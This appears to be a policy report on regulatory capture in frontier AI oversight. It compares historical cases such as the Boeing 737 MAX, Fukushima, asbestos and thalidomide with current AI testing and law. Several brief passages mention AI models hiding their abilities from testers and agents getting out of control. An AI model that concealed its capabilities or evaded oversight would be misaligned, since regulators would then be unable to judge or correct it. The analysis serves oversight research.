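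Leading the Future wants one national policy instead of separate state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. A campaign like this can influence politicians who never receive any money, because they can see what happened to its target. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz said it would oppose candidates who stood in the way of technology. One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study described a similar effect, saying that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

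AI companies have had mixed results in getting the federal government to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. The administration was more helpful to the companies. After an executive order on national AI policy, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026 members of both parties released a draft bill that would create national rules and temporarily override some state laws.

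Carpenter and Moss treat federal override of state laws as a possible tool of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. But a national AI law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. The public would lose most if state laws such as California's SB 53, which covers internal deployment, disappeared without replacement.

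| Case | Public loss | Shift towards the industry | Intent, and effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Arguable | Yes, but small | Intent clear; probably part of the cause |
| EU high-risk duties | Some, of uncertain size | Yes, a delay of 12 to 16 months | Intent clear; late standards may explain much of the delay |
| Elections and state laws | Depends on what replaces the state laws | Partial: help from the administration, defeat in the Senate in 2025 | Intent clear; effect of the money unknown |

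None of the three cases fully meets the test. Intent is the easiest part to show, because companies often say openly what they want. Election spending is especially hard to link to policy, since donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies have supported oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary vetting in the abandoned draft. When CAISI's future was in doubt in June 2026, OpenAI publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities and, according to the Hindustan Times, discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it over the objections of technology trade groups. New York also enacted the RAISE Act despite Leading the Future's opposition, although the governor first negotiated changes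 that brought it closer to California's law.

A sceptic could reply that asking for regulation is one of the oldest ways to capture it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that historians have often treated this letter as proof of capture, although it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

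The usual accusation against AI companies, that they want licences or safety rules smaller competitors can't afford, is not very convincing for frontier models, because the cost of building one already keeps most competitors out. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Critics accused Sam Altman of seeking such barriers in 2023, when he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. It argues that the greater danger comes from the many other groups that might try to influence an AI regulator, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies whose business AI threatens. If they succeeded,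 the result would probably be too much regulation.

A company may also support a mild rule to avoid a strict one, or a rule that matches what it already does, so that only its competitors have to change. The accord on AI that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 raises this worry. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. A company that writes its own commitments is likely to choose ones it can keep. But this would be regulatory capture only if the accord took the place of something stricter, and the administration had shown little sign of wanting compulsory rules.

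The best evidence of a company's sincerity is support for a rule that would burden it and that it can't escape. By this standard, backing a voluntary testing scheme is weak evidence. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is stronger evidence because the law binds Anthropic and carries penalties, though Anthropic was already doing much of what it requires. OpenAI's defence of CAISI is ambiguous. CAISI is small and can't stop a release, and OpenAI may have preferred it to the security agencies, which analysts thought might hold models back. But OpenAI also asked for CAISI to get more funding, which suggests it was willing to accept some scrutiny.

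These disagreements also mean that the industry has no single position. OpenAI backed an order that other companies tried to weaken, and Anthropic funded one side of an election campaign while OpenAI's president funded the other. When companies disagree, officials can choose which to listen to, and their choice may depend on what they already believe.

### Putting China first

Trump said he didn't sign the executive order on AI in May because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). If he meant it, he was judging which risk was worse, and the decision would not be capture just because some companies were pleased with it.

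The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies use the same argument. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned policymakers against regulation, saying America had to win an AI race with China. An official who has heard this many times may sincerely believe it. Carpenter and Moss would count that as cultural capture only if companies had deliberately spread the belief for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result. American officials also had plenty of reasons to worry about China before any AI company mentioned it.

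One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at decisions where competing with China conflicts with pleasing the industry. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and critics said the chips would help Chinese developers catch up. The decision is some evidence that the administration doesn't put the lead over China above everything else, but it isn't conclusive, because defenders answered that China would otherwise build its own chips faster. The June 2026 block on Anthropic's models, by contrast, is hard to explain if the government simply obeyed AI companies.

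Whichever explanation is right, the government's inaction isn't a sign of safety. The White House drafted the May order because Claude Mythos had alarmed officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. When Trump called off the ceremony, it wasn't because new tests had found the model harmless.

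## Which earlier dangers did expert agencies miss or excuse?

Agencies with large staffs and long experience have missed serious dangers in weapons, aircraft, nuclear power and public health. Sometimes they knew about a danger and let it continue, as Britain did with asbestos for most of the twentieth century. Each of the five cases here went wrong mainly at a different step between the danger and the response, although several went wrong at more than one.

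| Step that failed | Case | Early warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax outbreak, April 1979 | Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989 |
| Recognising the danger | Boeing 737 MAX | Simulator test at Boeing, late 2012 | Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes |
| Passing on the warning | Fukushima nuclear plant | Official earthquake forecast, 2002 | The plant still had no adequate defences when the tsunami came in March 2011 |
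| Power and means to act | Covid-19 in the United States | International emergency, 30 January 2020 | The country had no widespread testing until March |
| Acting in time | Asbestos in Britain | Factory inspectors' report for 1898 | The government completed its ban in 1999 |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, so foreign governments had no right to look inside the laboratories.

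In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. At least 68 died, according to EPFL Graph Search, a Swiss university's reference site, though the exact number is unknown. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the time outside researchers arrived in 1992, most hospital records had disappeared or were held by the KGB, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Anthrax*, a summary of a book on the investigation.

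American intelligence agencies had useful evidence but did not at first realise what it meant. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from spring 1979 after newspapers reported the anthrax outbreak. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The agencies concluded that the site had released anthrax into the air.

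They were right, and some outside scientists were wrong. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the meat story plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, but he later led the team that disproved it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Kanatjan Alibekov, former second-in-command at Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

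This is a point in favour of trusting officials with secret information, since they used it to reach the right answer more than a decade before the public had proof. But that information covered only one accident at one military site. Officials had little idea how large the programme was, or how much of it the supposedly civilian Biopreparat ran, until the head of one Biopreparat institute, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. Biopreparat had then been operating for about 15 years.

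A company that trains a model only for its own use resembles Sverdlovsk in one way, because outsiders can see the building and the power lines but not the work. But a government can require a company by law to open its records, and it can protect an employee who reports a danger. No Western government could do either in Sverdlovsk, so the case is a much better guide to a secret AI project in a rival country.

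### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. All 189 people on board died.

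The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of this work on the MAX to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found in the audit itself, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that the delegation system did not ensure that the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work were independent enough. Both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, he found, so the process itself was evidently inadequate.

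Boeing had information that would have helped the FAA. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

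After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated in an analysis dated 3 December 2018 that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which was expected to take until July 2019.

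The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which works out to one crash for every 9,600 years that a single aircraft is in service. Only a few hundred MAXs were flying that winter. If about 350 of them flew until July, they would have had roughly 200 years of service between them. That gives about a 2% chance of another crash before the fix was ready, which an official could have thought tolerable.

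The bigger mistake in the estimate was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. FAA staff apparently didn't know that one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed. If half of pilots failed, the same calculation would predict about one crash by July. The warning also didn't spread widely within the agency. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the analysis. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

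On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in circumstances very similar to those of an earlier MAX crash, killing all 157 people on board. China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, before any other major regulator. By 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore had done the same. That evening the FAA's acting head announced that its review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the MAX the following afternoon, after Boeing showed it how similar the two flights were. The other regulators had acted with less information about the aircraft than the FAA had.

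Of the five cases, this one is the most like AI, because in both a company examines its own product and officials depend on what it tells them. Boeing also changed MCAS during flight tests without redoing one of its safety analyses, much as an AI company may update a model after the government has tested it. But the FAA could ground every MAX in the United States in an afternoon, whereas CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model. Crashes are also impossible to overlook, and the wreckage helps investigators work out the cause.

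### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for waves of about 6 metres.

Experts had warned of something much worse:

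- In 2002 the Japanese government's own earthquake research body concluded that a quake large enough to cause a major tsunami could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast, including near Fukushima.
- In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Senior managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not build new defences in the meantime.
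- In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist, told a panel advising the regulator that TEPCO had failed to take account of an enormous tsunami that had struck the same coast in the year 869.
- On 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, TEPCO gave the regulator its 15.7-metre figure.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity, but it never ordered TEPCO to fix the problem. TEPCO's managers also kept their worst tsunami estimate from NISA for nearly three years.

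The chairman of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, wrote that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". After interviewing more than 1,000 people, the commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012). Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA, the nuclear regulator, and TEPCO as regulatory capture.

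The commission also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This is less convincing, because Okamura did question the company's assumptions and TEPCO's own engineers produced the alarming figure. Japanese culture also can't explain why American officials let the 737 MAX keep flying.

AI oversight has similar weak points. CAISI is part of a department whose job is to promote American business, and staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but its leaders did not understand how serious they were. The comparison works less well for remedies. TEPCO's managers had an estimate of the tsunami height in metres, and they could have built a higher wall or moved the emergency generators uphill. Nobody can yet give a minister a similar estimate of the risk that an AI agent will get out of control, or a remedy that engineers trust as much as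 a sea wall.

### Covid-19 in the United States

In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, produced it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100. Within five months, the country could not find out how many of its people had the new coronavirus.

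The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, designed its own coronavirus test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 4 February 2020, and the CDC began sending kits to state laboratories. Before using a kit on patients, each laboratory ran it on a sample that contained no virus. In many laboratories, the kit reacted as if the virus were present. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination and a design flaw.

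Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests while the official one didn't work, but the government had declared a public health emergency, which meant they needed the FDA's permission first. The rule was meant to block bad tests, but it also blocked good ones. The FDA relaxed it on 29 February. By then South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people, and the CDC was reporting only several hundred tested.

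Unlike in the earlier cases, officials knew about the virus, had the legal power to respond and wanted to test people. But they lacked a working test, and they used their legal power in a way that stopped others from supplying one. Other governments failed too. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites the Lancet Commission, a panel of experts that called the worldwide response a "massive global failure", and attributes part of the delay to real uncertainty about how the virus spread.

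The index did warn that no country was fully prepared, and it gave the United States a very low score for access to healthcare. But it mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories, laws and plans, because nobody could measure how well those would work in a pandemic that hadn't happened. The argument that governments can be relied on to detect and respond to dangerous AI systems also starts from what governments have.

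AI testers also have tools that they have never used in an emergency. Their job is much smaller than the CDC's, since they have a handful of companies to examine and don't need millions of kits. But their mistakes may be harder to notice. The laboratories noticed the CDC's mistake because they already knew the right answer for the blank sample. UK AISI's auditing game is a similar check on methods for catching models that hide their abilities. Without such a check, a faulty test could clear a dangerous model and nobody would notice.

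### Asbestos in Britain

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that can be spun like wool. In the factory inspectors' report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female inspectors, wrote that its dust looked sharp and jagged under a microscope and harmed workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man whose lungs the dust had damaged. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took much more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

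Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody checked whether the nine workmates had really died. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers, which unlike the British government would lose money if they guessed wrong, were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first proper study came in 1930, when two inspectors, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported on 363 workers:

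| Time in the job | Share with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 years | None |
| 20 years or more | 66% |
| All 363 workers | About 25% |

Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018) puts the share after 20 years at four-fifths. Either figure is probably too low, because the study missed people who had already left due to illness. The government responded within a year by introducing the world's first rules on asbestos dust. These did some good, and workers at one factory remarked that they could now see the clock on the wall.

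But the rules covered only some manufacturing processes, not the builders and insulation workers who handled the finished product. There were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, the evidence of harm grew. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, after the company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer that only months of exposure seemed enough to cause. Of 47 patients, all but two had been exposed to asbestos.

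The British government updated its asbestos rules in 1969 with a new limit on dust in factories. The limit took no account of cancer, and a later analysis suggested that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s, which many scientists considered the most dangerous kinds, and banned white asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, mostly because of work done decades ago.

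Part of the delay came from what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". The cancers took 20 to 40 years to appear, and factories kept reducing their dust. Whenever researchers showed that past conditions had killed people, the industry could answer that conditions had since improved. It would then take another 20 years to find out whether the new conditions were safe.

AI companies can make a similar argument whenever a test finds a fault, because they will usually have released a newer model by the time the results come out. GAO's covert test of four chatbots ended this way. But testers can examine the new model within weeks, without waiting decades for patients to fall ill. AI is also changing much faster than asbestos did, so a government that took even a tenth as long to act would probably be far too late.

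### Hindsight and the disasters that never happened

These cases make officials look worse than they deserve, for two reasons. The first is hindsight. People who know the outcome find the early warnings obvious because they forget everything else officials were reading at the time.

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, defends the British factory inspectors. He argues that there was no compelling evidence of the danger from asbestos before the late 1920s, and that the government then moved quickly, from an inquiry in 1928 to regulations in 1931. The inspectors' report for 1898 singled out asbestos as one of four dusty trades, but the next year's report gave it less than six lines in 536 pages. A standard book on dangerous trades from 1902 mentioned it once in 891 pages. The industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, the disease asbestos caused was easy to confuse with tuberculosis,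 and sick workers left the factories that inspectors visited.

He is persuasive about the general neglect before 1928, although even in 1906 it would have been easy to ask what had become of nine factory workers. His argument is a much weaker excuse for what came later. The 33 years from Deane's warning to the first regulations are only a third of the delay. During the other 68 years, officials had a study by their own inspectors, and for about 40 of those years they also had strong evidence that asbestos caused cancer.

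In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the state did not owe damages for the Fukushima disaster. The earthquake was much larger than the one forecast in 2002, and the majority thought a sea wall designed for the forecast would probably not have kept the water out. Criminal courts also acquitted TEPCO's former executives. Courts require stronger proof than commissions do, so these rulings don't refute the finding of collusion, but they do make it less certain that the disaster could have been prevented.

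The other distortion comes from the choice of cases. Suppose agencies face 50 serious dangers, stop 45 and miss five. The five failures lead to crashes, deaths and public inquiries, while the successes leave a few memos. Someone who learned about the agencies only from inquiries would think they always fail, when they succeed 90% of the time. The cases here were chosen because an agency failed, so they can't show how often expert agencies miss a danger. They show only that a well-funded agency can fail at any of the five steps.

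The 2011 tsunami also struck the much less well-known Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima was. Its owner had built it on higher ground, partly because one of the company's engineers had insisted on preparing for a very large wave. The reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter there.

Lists of ignored warnings also tend to leave out warnings that turned out to be wrong. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly influenza pandemic after an outbreak at an army base. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in a few months. The pandemic never came, some people developed a rare paralysing illness after vaccination, and the government abandoned the programme. An agency that acted on every warning as strong as Deane's or Okamura's would make more mistakes of this kind.

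Some failures are also missing from the record. No public inquiry examined Biopreparat while it was hidden, and without Pasechnik's defection Western governments might have gone on underestimating it for years. A danger that no agency has noticed and that hasn't yet killed anyone leaves even fewer documents than one an agency has quietly prevented.

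## Which earlier dangers did governments catch in time?

Thalidomide is the clearest case of a government preventing a disaster, because companies sold the drug in other countries but not in the United States. Governments also stopped most of the damage to the ozone layer and helped make flying far safer. These successes depended largely on legal power over companies and little on secret intelligence.

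### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy one to start with.

Since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans, companies had needed to show that a drug was safe before they could sell it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically. Kelsey understood that a drug had been approved this way once. If reviewers found the application incomplete, the company had to send more evidence and wait again.

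Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers all found problems. The chemist caught mistakes in the translations from German. The pharmacologist asked whether animals had tolerated large doses only because their bodies absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey found that most of the reports from about thirty doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for some time. Merrell, the company seeking approval to sell it in the United States, hadn't told her about this, although the drug's European labels probably already carried a warning. She reasoned that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months, and the FDA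 asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy.

The company kept pressing for approval of thalidomide, partly because sedatives sold best at Christmas. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that so many people had taken the drug that "had there been any problems with this they would have been observed". He was wrong, because doctors in Europe had already noticed more babies with severe limb defects but hadn't yet connected them with thalidomide. People who treat government inaction as a sign that AI is safe reason in much the same way as Murray.

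On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* puts the number of babies affected abroad in the thousands, and A Mighty Girl, an educational website, gives the commonly repeated figure of more than 10,000. In the United States the FDA found about 17, and roughly half of their mothers had got the drug overseas. The American figure leaves out miscarriages and stillbirths, and Kelsey didn't claim it was complete. But West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had several thousand affected babies, so the FDA's refusal to approve the drug clearly prevented a great deal of harm.

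The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market without recognising the danger. Kelsey was surprised by the news from Germany, and wrote that her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds". Nobody had shown that the drug was safe, and under American law that was enough to withhold approval. British and West German doctors had far more experience of thalidomide, but their countries had no comparable system of approval. The FDA had only about a dozen doctors reviewing new drugs, several of them part-time, but it could keep a drug off the market until the company produced better evidence.

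That power didn't cover drugs still in trials. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, telling many of them that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep much in the way of records. The FDA had a list of thirty or forty of these doctors. It didn't get the full list until late April 1962, almost five months after the German withdrawal, and then had to send inspectors to the doctors one by one. American federal law has a similar gap for AI models that companies use only internally.

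The near miss ended years of argument in Congress over a stricter drug law, which passed unanimously in 1962. Companies now had to send the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name the doctors running the trials and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to get patients' consent. The law also required proof that a drug worked and made companies wait for the FDA's approval, where before they could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object.

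### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs drift up to it intact, and sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

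Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and American officials hesitated. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a federal task force deferred its decision in 1975 until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. In September 1976 the academy supported the theory that CFCs destroy ozone but advised the government to wait. A month later, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway. From 15 October 1978, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most spray cans, with exceptions for products such as some medical inhalers.

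Companies had already begun to switch to other gases or to simple pumps. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of about 40% before the ban took effect. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. The EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control CFCs in them, but the United States didn't limit total production until 1988.

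In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* says that by 1984 the layer above their research station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Scientists had expected losses of about 1% a decade.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that NASA's software flagged ozone readings far outside the range it could reliably interpret, contrary to the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its computers threw out the low readings. The team was about nine months behind with its data, so it first saw the flagged readings from October 1983 in June 1984, or in August according to RealClimate (2017). It noticed them within hours and compared them with measurements from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed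 about twice as much ozone. The station's measurements were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, but the team doubted its own data until new measurements arrived that October.

Both authors worked at NASA and were defending their colleagues. But the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper, so it hadn't thrown the readings away. It could have confirmed them sooner with the British figures, but those weren't in the international archive that NASA used. One of the British scientists had written to a NASA centre in October 1983 to ask whether satellites showed the same low values, but there is no record that his letter reached the satellite team.

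In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that they agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. In 1990 they replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Bhartia and McPeters say the ozone hole arguably had little direct influence on the signing, although it greatly helped win public support for what followed. If so, governments agreed to the first cuts mainly because of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone.

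The results have been good. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its head expects the ozone layer to recover fully within a few decades, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026).

Governments may not deserve all the credit. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and another eight before the main phase-out date. The ozone layer could recover from a delay of that length, but officials couldn't have been sure of this in advance. Joe Farman, who led the British team, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

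### Commercial aviation

Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague. By this measure, flying had become about 39 times safer.

Officials learned about most of aviation's dangers from crashes, after people had died, and then made it hard for the industry to forget the lessons. In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft. Large airliners must carry recorders that survive a crash, and airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately.

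Those reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been fully separate from the FAA's parent department since 1975. The board works out why an accident happened and recommends changes, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. The department has to reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days. Because the board's investigators didn't approve the aircraft, they have less reason to protect the people who did.

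Governments took longer to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them and shares the lessons with the whole industry.

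Regulation explains only part of the improvement in airline safety. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines lose customers after crashes. Regulators can also still miss a fault in a new aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX. The biggest problem with aviation as a model for AI is that its regulators could learn from accidents, because even the worst crash kills hundreds of people and leaves the rest of the system working. Learning from accidents might suit minor AI failures, but it would be a terrible way to learn about a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

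### How often are governments too cautious?

To find out how often governments act on warnings that prove false, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in a European Environment Agency volume on early warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms for a previous volume, but received no suitable examples.

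Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at reviews by national ones, and at individual studies if there were no reviews.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
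| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin is a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a process that doesn't matter in humans. American officials required a warning label on it in 1977. The other three cases were the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a flu pandemic that never came, official reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation, and advice to plant extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease that turned out milder than expected. Only two of the four, saccharin and irradiated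 food, involved restrictions on a product.

The 88 cases came from lists by critics of regulation, so finding only four false alarms mainly shows that those lists were unreliable. It doesn't show what share of all regulations were mistaken. The count also depends heavily on the standard of proof, because it is hard to show that anything is harmless. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36. The categories also don't measure whether a real risk was large enough to justify the rules against it.

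Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the full list so that anyone can re-sort it. Some of their choices are odd. They put BSE among the unsettled cases, although scientists had linked it to a fatal human disease. They left out the MMR scare because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although parents who believed the alarm refused it for their children.

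Even so, the review gives good reason to doubt that governments often ban things needlessly. That doesn't make their inaction more reassuring, because officials who act only on very strong evidence will raise few false alarms but miss more real dangers. Hansen and Tickner suspect that regulators have tended to wait for such evidence.

### What AI oversight has and lacks

Six conditions recur in the successful cases, although not every case had all six. The ratings for AI are judgements. The worst gaps are in the United States, where most leading developers are based.

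| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required before sale | Thalidomide, aviation | Absent | No American or EU regulator has to approve a model before release, and the US executive order on testing rules out a licence |
| Burden of proof on the maker | Thalidomide, aviation | Partly met | Some laws require companies to assess risks and publish safety plans, but none makes them prove that a model is safe before release |
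| Data the regulator can check | Ozone, aviation | Partly met | The European Commission can demand documents and test models, while American and British testers depend on companies' consent |
| Independent investigators | Aviation | Partly met | Outside groups have investigated incidents, but at a company's invitation |
| Measurable harm | Ozone, aviation | Partly met | Testers can count successful cyberattacks, but nobody can reliably measure the risk of losing control of a model |
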